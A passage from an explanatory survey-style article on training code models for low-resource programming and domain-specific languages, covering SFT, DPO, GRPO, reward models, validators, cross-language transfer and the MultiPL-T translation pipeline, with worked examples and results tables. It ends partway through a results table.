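# Preference and Feedback Alignment for Low-Resource Programming and Domain-Specific Languages

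## Three shortages, and how models learn from feedback

A large language model learns to program in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of source code and prose, which teaches it the syntax and conventions of the languages that appear there often. Post-training then shapes how the model responds to requests. Developers show it good answers, have people or other models compare its answers, or run its programs and reward the ones that work. These comparisons and test results are feedback, and feedback alignment means using them to bring the model's code closer to what programmers want.

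Developers who train models for Python or JavaScript have plenty of material for both stages. There is much less for OCaml and Racket, two functional languages with small communities, and for Fortran, which scientists still use for heavy numerical work. There is even less for Verilog, which engineers use to describe digital circuits; Structured Text, a language for industrial controllers; and the configuration languages companies create for internal use.

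### Which languages count as low-resource

A low-resource language is a programming language with little public code to train on. *A Survey on LLM-based Code Generation* (Joel, Wu and Fard, 2024) defines the class by scarcity online rather than popularity. It counts Rust and Swift as low-resource, though it cites 3.5 million developers for Rust and 4.5 million for Swift. A domain-specific language (DSL) is a formal language built for one kind of task, such as Verilog for circuits or Ansible for setting up servers. Most DSLs are also low-resource, but SQL, a DSL for querying databases, has a great deal of public code.

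The amount of public code in a language is usually measured using The Stack v2, a collection that the open research project BigCode drew mainly from the Software Heritage archive. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) ran a classifier over the files, found 658 languages and dropped 39 after inspecting samples, leaving 619. Ten of these make up more than 90% of the data, according to *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025). JavaScript accounts for 17.04%, Java 8.38% and Python 3.56%, while Lua, a small scripting language, accounts for 0.53%, R 0.35%, Julia 0.10% and Fortran 0.07%. There is no agreed threshold for calling a language low-resource, but Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues set theirs at roughly half a percent.

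These shares need careful interpretation. The classifier counts file formats such as Markdown and HTML as languages, and HTML alone fills about 2,420 GB, ten times as much as Python. Lozhkov and colleagues removed most of the HTML before training their StarCoder2-15B model. In the process, Python's share of the 32 popular languages they list rose from 3.6% to about 10%. Julia shrank from 6.1 GB to 1.8 GB, so the model trained on about a hundred times as much Python as Julia. The collection also omits code under copyleft and commercial licences, and code that companies never released. It therefore shows only how much public code a model can learn from, which for an old industrial language may be a small part of what exists.

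In *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs*, Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2023) found that StarCoderBase, an earlier open model, generally scored higher on languages that made up a larger share of its training data. The model's source collection held 64 GB of Python, around 1 GB of OCaml and half a gigabyte of Racket and its parent language Scheme.

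### Code, raters and test harnesses

A shortage of pretraining data explains only part of the gap. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues point to a second shortage in post-training, which needs curated example solutions and environments that can run a model's program and check whether it works. People who know the language well have to build both, and they are hard to find for Julia or Fortran.

This second gap has a human part and a machine part, and a language can lack one without the other. The human part is expert raters who can judge which of two programs is better. They are expensive even for common languages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) puts the cost of a serious collection effort at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and notes that buyers must book coding annotators weeks ahead. A team that needs people who can judge idiomatic OCaml has far fewer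 to choose from.

The machine part is the test harness, which consists of the tests and the software that compiles, runs and checks a program, so a compiler is only one piece of it. Moving a set of Python problems to another language requires translating the function signatures and the tests. MultiPL-E, the standard benchmark built this way, needs about 500 lines of translator code per language. For circuits, the harness is called a testbench. It feeds signals into a simulated design and compares the outputs with the expected ones.

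| Language | Public code | Expert raters | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCaml | Little | Few | A good compiler with strict type checking; tests often need translating |
| Verilog | Little | Few, mostly working hardware engineers | Simulators are available; testbenches are scarce |
| A company's private configuration language | None | Only the company's own staff | Perhaps a validator that checks the form of a file |

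Rust would add a fourth row with a different pattern of shortages, since it has a modest amount of public code but millions of users who could act as raters. The pattern matters because each training method needs a different resource. Supervised fine-tuning needs written solutions, and preference training needs judgements. Reinforcement learning from automatic checks needs neither, but it does need problems and a harness to score the answers.

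### Learning from examples

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, is further training of a pretrained model on example prompts with good answers. The calculation is the same as in pretraining. For every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the example answer, the model assigns a probability given everything before it, and training lowers the sum

loss = −Σ log π(token | prompt and earlier tokens),

where π stands for the model's probabilities. Developers leave the tokens of the prompt out of the sum, since the aim is to produce answers and not to predict questions. They also use much smaller steps than in pretraining, typically by a factor of ten to a hundred.

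The examples can come from a model instead of people. In rejection sampling, a model generates many answers to each prompt, and developers run SFT only on the answers that pass some check.

SFT has a known weakness in that its loss is computed token by token, while users care about whole answers (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*). For example, an OCaml function with one misspelt identifier scores almost perfectly on the token loss but does not compile.

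### Learning from comparisons

A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with a label marking the better one. Raters usually find it easier to choose between two programs than to write a good one, so pairs were the natural next source of feedback once models could produce plausible answers.

To turn pairs into something a computer can optimise, most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that raters' choices are a noisy reflection of the scores. If A and B are two answers, then

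P(A preferred to B) = S(r(A) − r(B)), with S(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it.

A reward model is a network trained to supply these scores. Developers usually take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and train it on pairs with the loss −log S(r(A) − r(B)), where A is the answer the rater chose. In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then scores new answers from the model being trained. A second term in the objective penalises that model for drifting away from the reference model, a frozen earlier copy of it, because a reward model is only reliable on answers like those in its training data.

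That recipe involves several large networks and is hard to keep stable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their starting point is that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. If β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting and π₀ is the reference model, the best possible model gives an answer y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

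where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities for one prompt add up to one. Nobody can compute Z in practice, since it sums over every possible answer. But the equation also runs backwards, from model to reward:

r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z.

Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of their scores, so Z cancels, and what remains is a loss that depends on nothing but the two models' probabilities:

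DPO loss = −log S( β · log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β · log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on this loss. For example, a prompt might ask for the sum of a list in OCaml, with a chosen answer A that folds over the list and a rejected answer B that updates a mutable counter in a loop. At the start, the model equals its reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If after some steps the model gives A twice its original probability and B half its original probability, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63. Further training continues to raise A's probability relative to B's.

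Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient (the direction and size of the change to the model) raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, with a weight that grows the more the model's implied scores favour B over A. In their experiments, a version without this weight could make the model degenerate. But when an unreliable rater labels the worse program as better, a model that already ranks the two correctly is treated as badly mistaken and gets a strong push towards the worse one.

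The loss does not require the chosen answer to be right. Lambert notes that "chosen" means only better than the alternative shown, and that models can learn from pairs in which both answers are wrong. In a language the model handles poorly, both answers usually are wrong. If a model solves a Racket problem once in twenty attempts, two independent attempts both fail about 90% of the time. The rater must then decide which program is less broken, which is harder and takes more specialised knowledge than telling a working program from a faulty one.

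### Learning from automatic checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with a program called a verifier. The model generates answers, the verifier scores each one, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely, so no one has to write or compare solutions. For code, the verifier can be a compiler, a test suite or a simulator, and the reward is usually 1 for a program that passes every check and 0 otherwise.

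Finished models are also evaluated by running their code against tests. Most code benchmarks follow the format of HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. The model receives a function signature and a comment describing the task, and the function it writes must pass every hidden test. Pass@1 is the share of problems solved by a single sampled answer. Because sampling is random, evaluators draw several answers per problem and average the results, so a problem where 3 of 20 answers pass contributes 15%. Pass@k, a looser measure, is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. Pass@1 in Python stopped distinguishing strong models long ago. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) puts the best HumanEval results above 95%.

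The RLVR algorithm that appears most often in work on low-resource languages is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage:

advantage of answer i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage, lowers it for those with a negative one, and clips the change to limit how far each update moves the model.

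For example, a prompt asks for an OCaml function that removes duplicates from a list, and the model samples a group of four answers. One passes, one does not compile and two return the wrong elements, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

- The mean is 0.25.
- The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433.
- The passing answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73.
- Each failing answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

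The advantages sum to zero, apart from rounding. The program that does not compile gets the same advantage as the two near misses because the reward does not distinguish them. Some software divides by G − 1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation, which changes the advantages to +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the factors that affect how informative the estimate is.

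If all four answers fail, every reward is 0 and the mean is 0, so every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, and implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Each advantage is therefore 0, and the reward contributes no gradient. The model learns nothing from the four programs, even though they take as much computing time as any others. The same happens when every answer passes, but that is rarely the problem with a low-resource language.

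Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the general rule. If k of G answers pass, the update points from the failing answers towards the passing ones, and its size carries the factor √(k(G − k))/G. That factor is simply the group's standard deviation. It peaks when half the answers pass and vanishes when all agree. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the chance of a silent group is

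p^G + (1 − p)^G.

With groups of eight answers, a prompt that the model solves 50% of the time fails to provide a learning signal less than 1% of the time. This failure rate rises to 66% for prompts with a 5% success rate and 92% for those with a 1% success rate. Larger groups help but take more compute. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 50% success rate needs 11 answers to provide 95% of the signal that an unlimited group would give, while a prompt with a 5% success rate needs 69.

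This arithmetic is why a shortage of pretraining code leads to a shortage of feedback, even with a perfect harness. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues sampled Fortran programs from a 4-billion-parameter model before training it, using as many attempts as in a full training run, and 158 passed. The run had 5,369 problems with 32 answers each, so fewer than 3% of the groups could have included a passing program at the start, but that was enough for the model to begin learning.

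One GRPO variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation because the division gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all answers agree. Lambert cautions that a prompt with one success among many failures may be especially worth learning from. By Bay and Yearick's formulas, one success in a group of 32 gives about 35% as much training signal as an even split under GRPO, and about 12% as much under Dr. GRPO. In their simulation of 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO improved results on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. The simulation, with one adjustable number per prompt, is far simpler than a language model writing Fortran, but the division seems worth keeping where single successes provide most of the signal. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups that give no signal and samples new prompts to replace them, which keeps each update useful but doesn't make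 hard problems easier.

### What "preference" covers in a formal language

Lambert introduces preferences by asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, a question no fact can settle. By contrast, much of what a programmer wants from code is a matter of fact, such as whether a function sorts its input, and tests can check it, at least for the inputs they try. Developers can then build preference pairs without a rater, using a program that passes the tests as the chosen answer and one that fails as the rejected answer.

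Such pairs reflect only what the tests measure. Programmers also want code that is readable, follows the language's conventions (its idiom) and respects house rules, such as which library a team uses or how it names things. Two programs can produce the same output for every input and still differ in all of these ways. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* likewise treats quality, maintainability and efficiency as properties that a verdict of right or wrong doesn't settle. Efficiency is the easiest of these to measure, since a test harness can time a program.

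Cassano and colleagues measured the split directly in Racket. They had trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Racket functions that another model had translated from Python, keeping only translations that passed tests. Pass@1 on Racket problems rose from 4.7% to 11.3%. For each of the 35 problems that the model could solve both before and after this training, they gave one working program from each version to two graders with long experience of teaching Racket. The graders did not know which version had written each program. Using a 15-point rubric, they deducted points for things like nested conditionals where Racket has a cleaner form. The largest deduction, 3 points, was for looping where recursion would do.

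The average fell from 13.4 to 12.8. This is weak evidence that the training harmed style, because the drop is small, the problems were few and fairly easy, and the graders differed by more than a point on 15 of the 70 programs. The scores themselves are more informative than the drop, because programs that passed all their tests still lost, on average, between one and a half and just over two points for style. Where the trained model did worse, it tended to iterate where a Racket programmer would recurse, a sign of the Python ancestry.

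Some of the checks that people make could be automated. A simple script could enforce several items on that rubric, such as the rules against overlong lines and the use of `car` and `cdr`, old Lisp names for which Racket has clearer equivalents. A company can also write some of its house rules into a validator. It is harder to automate judgments about whether a helper function is redundant or a recursive version would be simpler, because these depend on what the program is for and what experienced users of the language consider normal. For Python, many people can make such judgments and there is plenty of text to consult, whereas for Racket the work fell to two teachers with a rubric.

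## What carries over from Python and other common languages

A programmer who knows binary search from Python doesn't have to relearn it for Julia, because only the notation and libraries change. If a model stores its programming knowledge in a similarly general form, developers could do their feedback training in Python, where problems and tests are plentiful, and the model would also get better at Julia. Researchers call this zero-shot cross-language transfer. They train a model on a task in a source language, then test it on the same task in a target language in which it has seen no examples of that task.

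Pretraining on one programming language can help a model with another. *Scaling Laws for Code* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on 128 billion tokens, either one language's data used twice or equal parts of two languages. Adding C# to Java lowered the loss on unseen Java code by about 20% compared with repeating the Java. For most other languages the gains were a few percent, and Python usually got slightly worse. But the study had 64 billion tokens for each of its seven languages, far more than anyone has for OCaml, and a lower loss does not guarantee more working programs.

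### Reinforcement learning in one language, tests in another

In *Parallel-SFT*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether gains from feedback training carry over between programming languages. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, with RLVR on 6,617 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and held back 377 more for testing. For each of three target languages, Go, PHP and Ruby, they compared training in the target itself with training in each of ten other languages, including Python, C++, Bash and Lua.

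Training in the target language improved results steadily, but training in another language brought little improvement on average across the ten source languages and sometimes made results in the target language worse. The starting model had already been through DPO, which might have interfered, so Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with models they had fine-tuned themselves from the base version and again found weak transfer.

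Go, PHP and Ruby, chosen partly for their moderate popularity, all have far more public code than OCaml or Fortran. The model had therefore seen a good deal of all three in pretraining, yet transfer to them still failed.

### The same questions in eight languages

Wu and colleagues suspected that the model's knowledge of each language is too separate, so that RL in Python mostly improves Python. Before RL, they fine-tune the model on parallel programs, which do the same thing in different languages and each follow a nearly identical English instruction. They call this method Parallel-SFT.

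To make them, they took contest problems with Python solutions and had a much larger model, Llama-4-Maverick, translate the solutions. About 57% of the translations passed the problems' tests, and they discarded the rest. This left 3,111 questions with an average of 181 working programs per language. From this pool they drew three training sets of 142,000 programs each and added the same general instruction data to all of them:

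- **One language:** every program is in the source language of the later RL stage.
- **Eight languages, parallel:** every question has answers in all eight languages.
- **Eight languages, non-parallel:** every question has answers in only one of the eight.

Each set covers all 3,111 questions and averages about 46 programs per question, which in the parallel set is roughly six per language. The parallel and non-parallel sets have equal numbers of questions, programs and languages, so any advantage of the parallel set must come from how its programs are matched. None of the three sets contains Go, PHP or Ruby.

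For comparison, Wu and colleagues also trained an "oracle" with both SFT and RL in the target language. It represents the case where a developer has enough target-language data not to need transfer.

After RL in C++ or Python, the parallel models transferred best to Go, PHP and Ruby. With C++ as the source, training on the non-parallel set also beat training on the single-language set, so some of the benefit comes from seeing more languages. On languages that had appeared in the SFT data, parallel training followed by RL in Python even beat the oracle. Wu and colleagues conjecture that learning is more effective in a language the model handles well.

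The parallel data did not hurt performance in Python itself. After 500 steps of RL in Python, pass@1 was 12.4% with the parallel set and 12.5% with the non-parallel one, a difference well within the margin of error. The problems are hard for a model of this size, which still failed about seven attempts in eight.

The researchers then compared the models' internal representations of 312 unfamiliar programs, each written in Go, PHP and Ruby. At each layer, they checked whether a Go program's representation was closer to that of its PHP translation than to those of the other PHP programs. Matching programs were most similar in the middle layers, where models do their more abstract processing, and Parallel-SFT increased the similarity most there. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the researchers did not alter the representations to see whether transfer changed.

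Wu and colleagues give several reasons why transfer is much easier between natural languages than between programming languages. Ordinary text contains accidental translations, whereas a code file almost always uses one language. An earlier analysis of Google's PaLM model found parallel sentences in 0.34% of its pretraining data, more than 30 million pairs. People also discuss the same subjects in every natural language, but programmers use each programming language for particular jobs, so a Python script that trains a language model rarely has a Ruby counterpart. Finally, most English words have a translation, but a programming language without classes has no keywords for them. The argument applies even more strongly to Verilog, since a circuit description has hardly any counterpart in ordinary Python.

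Wu and colleagues used only models with 8 billion parameters, and none were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They expect the gains to persist in larger reasoning models but have not tested this. They also did not tune the proportions or order of the training data.

### Studies that found transfer

Other researchers have reported much better results. Baltaji, Pujar and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer in Programming Languages*, fine-tuned CodeT5, a model with only 220 million parameters, separately on each source language and task. They tested the resulting 58 models on up to 41 target languages. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1. For repair, the score measures how closely the output text matches the correct program. The other scores measure classification accuracy.

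| Task | Fine-tuned on the same language | Fine-tuned on another language | Not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether two programs do the same thing | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Repair a damaged program | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Decide whether a program compiles | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Name the algorithmic techniques used | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

Low-resource languages benefited as well. On recognising equivalent programs, Julia rose from 0.49 to 0.83 and Scheme, Racket's parent language, from 0.49 to 0.78.

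The choice of source language mattered, but less than having one at all. Among the six sources available for every task, JavaScript and Java worked best for low-resource targets. Python and C++ worked worst, which is inconvenient because they have the most contest solutions to train on. Some of the best pairings were predictable, such as Ruby for Crystal, whose syntax imitates Ruby's, but others were odd, such as Haskell for COBOL. On average, shared keywords and names were the best predictors of a good match.

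Yun, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Language Boundaries*, tried to map the relationships between programming languages directly. They had GPT-4o write 39,900 snippets illustrating 21 features, such as loops and exception handling, in 19 languages. They converted the snippets to numerical vectors and grouped the languages by similarity into six families, including one with C, C++, Java and Swift, and another with Haskell and Scala.

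To test the map, they fine-tuned the 15.5-billion-parameter StarCoderBase on Java or Python, using 1,500 code samples with descriptions, and then tested it on Kotlin, Swift, Haskell and AppleScript. Scores for summarising code in English rose by 6% to 20% relative to the original model, and scores for finding code from a description rose by 5% to 18%. Kotlin and Swift gained more from Java, and AppleScript more from Python. However, the map puts Kotlin in a different family from Java, so the families are a rougher guide than these results suggest.

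In *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models for Low-Resource Programming Languages*, Chen, Fard and colleagues (2022) found that fine-tuning on languages chosen for their similarity to Ruby worked better for summarising and searching Ruby code than fine-tuning on all available languages together.

### Why the results differ

These studies tested models on different tasks. To summarise a Swift function, a model has to read Swift but write English. To recognise equivalent programs, it only has to output a label. To solve a contest problem in Ruby, it has to write correct Ruby, and a single syntax error can make the program fail every test. Code repair is closer to this last task, and it had the largest loss in the table from using another language, at 0.23. However, a repaired program can score well on text overlap even if it doesn't run.

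The training stage probably matters too. Before fine-tuning, CodeT5 scored 0.01 because it had never learnt what to output when asked to name algorithmic techniques. Examples in any language could teach it the task. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could already respond to programming problems, so it could not gain in the same way. RL made the tokens of successful answers more likely, and all of those tokens were in the source language.

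For code generation, Baltaji and colleagues prompted the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 instead of fine-tuning a model. They gave it three solved examples in a source language and asked for a function in the target language. Wu and colleagues point out that this often worked less well than giving no examples, which agrees with their own result.

The choice of source language explains less. Wu and colleagues averaged results over ten source languages, including JavaScript and Java, which worked well as sources for Baltaji and colleagues. Such an average could hide the benefit of one good source, but it would still show a general benefit. Advice to train on a close relative is also of little use when a language has none, and Fortran and Haskell are among the most isolated languages on the similarity map.

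RL can carry over in other conditions. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a model trained with a program verifier, a tool that checks whether code provably meets its specification and reports what is wrong if it doesn't. The model's success rate on DafnyBench, a benchmark in the proof-oriented language Dafny, rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. It also improved on problems in a proof language it had never trained on, perhaps because it had learnt how to work with a verifier, a skill that isn't specific to one language. The Parallel-SFT models wrote each program without a verifier's feedback.

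### Carrying a validator across languages

Wu and colleagues concede that transfer has little practical value for contest problems. The tests only compare a program's printed output with the expected text, so they work in any language, and a developer who wants a model to write better Ruby can train it in Ruby. Transfer becomes useful when such tests don't exist.

This is why they also studied code validation, in which a model judges whether a program correctly solves a given problem. Training a validator requires programs in a particular language that are already known to be right or wrong. If a validator trained on Python also worked for Racket, it could act as a reward model and score Racket programs that have no tests.

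Wu and colleagues trained validators on 6,400 human submissions to Codeforces in C++ or Python, then tested them on 1,502 submissions in Go, 992 in PHP and 1,150 in Ruby. Half of the test submissions in each language were correct. Parallel-SFT again improved transfer overall. They had no oracle this time because the target languages had too few submissions to train one, but this is also the situation in which a developer would want transfer.

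A learned score can replace tests as the reward in RL, at least on contest problems. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on preference pairs in which the chosen program passed every test and the rejected one failed at least one, then used its scores as the reward in GRPO. Across four benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 25.0% before training, 37.0% after training with real tests, and 38.6% after training with the learned scores. Training with two existing reward models gave 29.3% and 33.2%. To guard against broken code that looked plausible, *CodeScaler* gave a reward of zero to anything that did not parse. That safeguard would be easy to keep in OCaml or Fortran, which have good compilers.

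In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) measured how well reward models transfer between programming languages. They trained four versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 preference pairs each, varying only the languages. The pairs covered correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. The table shows how often each version preferred the better program, where guessing would give 50%.

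| Languages in training | Average over eight languages | C# | Go | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 85.3% | 82.9% | 88.0% | 87.1% | 85.2% |
| High-resource only | 84.9% | 81.0% | 83.8% | 88.4% | 85.3% |
| Java only | 81.4% | 78.5% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 81.4% |
| Python only | 78.6% | 69.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 86.0% |

Training on a mixture of common languages worked almost as well as training on all eight, which is encouraging for anyone without pairs in their target language. Training on Python alone worked worst. Python transferred best to other languages that check types only when a program runs, such as JavaScript, while Java transferred better to languages that check types beforehand, as OCaml and Fortran do. Paul and colleagues describe the differences between languages as small for all four versions, but the Python-only model fell from 86.0% in Python to 69.5% in C#.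 The drop could be larger for OCaml, which is scarcer than any of the eight languages.

High accuracy can also hide a weakness that matters in training. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) studied low-compute predictors that use a model's internal signals to estimate whether a program is correct, without running it. The predictors still worked on a new benchmark, but largely because they identified problems on which the model tends to fail. They were much less able to rank different answers to the same problem.

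GRPO depends on that ranking. Suppose a validator gives 0.2 to all eight answers to a hard problem and 0.9 to all eight answers to an easy one. It predicts success well overall, but neither group provides a training signal because every answer within it gets the same score. The Codeforces accuracy that Wu and colleagues report could partly reflect skill at telling easy problems from hard ones, because they balanced correct and incorrect programs within each language but not within each problem. The Themis scores are better evidence of ranking ability, since both programs in a pair answer the same prompt.

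According to *Aletheia* (2026), even large models that judge code without running it are also easily misled by rewrites that leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Switching to a different programming language changes the code much more than renaming variables does.

Verilog gives some indication of how well general models judge code in a low-resource language. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) summarises RTLReview-Bench, a test in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy circuit modules. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. If only one of eight sampled answers is correct, a judge with the 59% rejection rate would reject it more often than not.

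## Writing training examples for a language with little public code

Even if a model carries over knowledge from Python, it still has to learn the target language's syntax and libraries from examples. Existing public code is the easiest source of examples. Developers can give the language a larger share of the pretraining data, or fine-tune a pretrained model on that code again.

### Using the existing code more

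Orlanski, Xiao and colleagues (2023) tried the first approach in *Measuring The Impact Of Programming Language Distribution*. They trained models of 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters on 14 languages, either in natural proportions or with more weight on the scarcest, such as Haskell, Julia and R. In the seven scarcest languages, programs from the models trained on natural proportions passed an average of 5.1% of each problem's tests. Rebalancing without repeating any file raised this to 9.5%, and allowing each file to appear twice raised it to 10.5%.

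The first step nearly doubled a very low score, but the second pass over the same files added less than a point. Training on distinct code helps, but there is little of it in a scarce language. The benefit was also smaller for larger models. Compared with training in natural proportions, the chance of solving a problem within 100 attempts rose by 112% for the smallest model and by 19% for the largest.

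Cassano and colleagues tried the second approach by fine-tuning StarCoderBase-1B for three more passes over all the Lua, OCaml and Scheme in its training collection. They used Scheme in place of Racket because files with Racket's usual extension had accidentally been left out of the collection. The model barely improved in OCaml and Racket and got worse in Lua.

Developers often create Python training data by having a model write new examples based on a few handwritten ones. Cassano and colleagues tried this with Racket, giving StarCoderBase-15B five handwritten functions and asking for five more. Four of the five had bugs, and two of those called helper functions that did not exist. A model that writes poor Racket cannot produce a good Racket dataset unless its mistakes are removed.

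### MultiPL-T: translating tested Python

Cassano and colleagues' answer was MultiPL-T, a pipeline that turns Python functions into tested functions in another language. The model writes Python tests well, and an ordinary program can translate a simple test reliably, so the tests can catch the model's errors in the language it knows badly. The pipeline has seven steps:

1. **Select functions.** From 22.3 million public Python functions, keep those that have a descriptive comment, return a value, use only the standard library and pass a type checker. Remove unfinished functions and benchmark problems. This leaves 432,361.
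2. **Write tests.** StarCoder-15B writes five sets of tests for each function. Run them on the function and discard those that fail. About 158,000 functions keep at least one test.
3. **Check coverage.** Discard functions whose tests run less than 90% of their lines, which leaves 133,168.
4. **Translate the function.** Give StarCoderBase-15B the comment and signature in the target language, together with the original Python. Sample 50 candidates, or 100 for OCaml, where it fails more often.
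5. **Translate the tests.** Use the translator from MultiPL-E, which contains no language model. If it cannot convert any of a function's tests, drop the function.
6. **Filter.** Keep every candidate that passes all the tests, then remove near-duplicates.
7. **Fine-tune** a model on what remains.

For example, the Python function might be

```python
def greet(name):
    """Return a greeting, or a general one if name is None."""
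    if name is None:
        return "Hello"
    return "Hello, " + name
```

with the tests `greet(None) == "Hello"` and `greet("Ada") == "Hello, Ada"`. OCaml needs to know the type of `name`, which the Python code does not state. The pipeline infers it from the tests: one passes a string and the other passes nothing, so the OCaml type is `string option`. The second test therefore becomes `greet (Some "Ada") = "Hello, Ada"`. Many candidates will fail. One that joins the strings with `+`, as Python does, won't compile, because OCaml reserves `+` for integers. A candidate that passes is

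```ocaml
let greet (name : string option) : string =
  match name with
  | None -> "Hello"
  | Some n -> "Hello, " ^ n
```

The final datasets ranged from 37,592 functions for R to 48,194 for Lua. Removing near-duplicates shrank the Lua set from 1.4 million functions and cut training time from 12 hours to under 30 minutes, with almost no change in pass@1.

The table shows pass@1 on the translated HumanEval problems before and after fine-tuning. The models came out between 2023 and January 2024, so the scores don't show how current models perform.

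| Model | OCaml | Racket | R | Julia | Lua |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-1B | 1.5% → 9.7% | 4.7% → 11.3% | 5.4% → 8.9% | 11.3% → 15.6% | 12.1% → 17.3% |
| StarCoderBase-15B | 6.9% → 19.9% | 11.8% → 21.0% | 10.2% → 17.3% | 21.1% → 35.2% | 26.6% → 31.0% |
| Code Llama 34B | 18.3% → 27.4% | 15.9% → 29.1% | 18.2% → 25.5% | 31.8% → 43.5% | 38.1% → 43.9% |
| Code Llama 70B | 23.2% → 29.3% | 21.9% → 33.1% | 23.0% → 28.5% | 41.9% → 44.5% | 41.7% → 44.9% |

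A 15-billion-parameter model generated all of this data, yet training on it improved a model nearly five times larger. This is possible because the data includes only translations that passed the tests. When Cassano and colleagues trained on untested Racket translations instead, StarCoderBase-15B fell from 11.8% to 11.6%. The 1-billion-parameter model still rose to 8.6%, but it had reached 11.3% with tested data.

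Fine-tuning the 1-billion-parameter model on the selected Python functions themselves left its Python score unchanged at about 15%, which also supports the point about distinct code. The model had already seen those functions in pretraining, whereas the translations were new to it.

### What the pipeline leaves out

For many functions, none of the candidates passes. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues say about 30% of prompts yield a working program, but the share varies widely by language. In Cassano and colleagues' sample of 1,000 functions, with 50 attempts each, the share was 69% for Lua, 57% for Racket and 24% for OCaml.

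The functions lost are mostly the hard ones. If the model translates a function correctly 20% of the time, 50 attempts give about ten working versions. At a success rate of 1%, the chance of getting at least one is 39%, and at 0.1% it is 5%. The dataset therefore consists mostly of functions that the model could nearly always translate, with few that would teach it something hard. More sampling would help but take much more computing. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues estimate that their own problems, which are harder, would need about ten times as much for a similar yield.

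The first step narrows the data too, because every example is a single function that depends only on the standard library. To see whether this harmed the models, Cassano and colleagues wrote 14 problems that involve user-defined types, helper functions or outside libraries. After fine-tuning, StarCoderBase-15B's score fell from 50.6% to 42.9% in OCaml but rose from 28.4% to 41.3% in Racket. The OCaml drop amounts to about one problem, so it is only weak evidence of overfitting.

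Types are another problem. MultiPL-T handles only some built-in Python types, excludes classes, and needs a matching type in the target language for every value in a test. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues point out that the natural way to represent data in a language may not match Python's, and that getting the mapping right takes deep knowledge of the language. For instance, a Python dictionary becomes an OCaml association list, which is a list of pairs. An OCaml programmer with many entries would normally choose a map or a hash table, because both are much faster to search.

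The tests do not check style either, so translations with the Python habits that the Racket teachers marked down can still pass. These habits are hard to avoid because the prompt gives the model the original Python program to imitate, and including that program raised the share of functions with a working Racket translation from 35% to 57%. For OCaml, which resembles Python less, including it slightly lowered the share.

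### When examples in the prompt work better

Putting a few examples in the prompt is an alternative to fine-tuning that leaves the model unchanged and avoids the expense of training. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2025), in *Enhancing Code Generation for Low-Resource Languages*, compared the two on R and Racket. They fine-tuned on the MultiPL-T datasets. Their prompts contained either two Python functions with their translations, two solved problems in the target language, or a list of rules for converting Python syntax. The rules helped least. The table shows pass@1 for the three sizes of the instruction-tuned DeepSeek Coder, an open model family from 2023.

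| Size and language | No help | Two translations in the prompt | Two solved problems in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, R | 13.9% | 13.8% | 14.1% | 16.7% |
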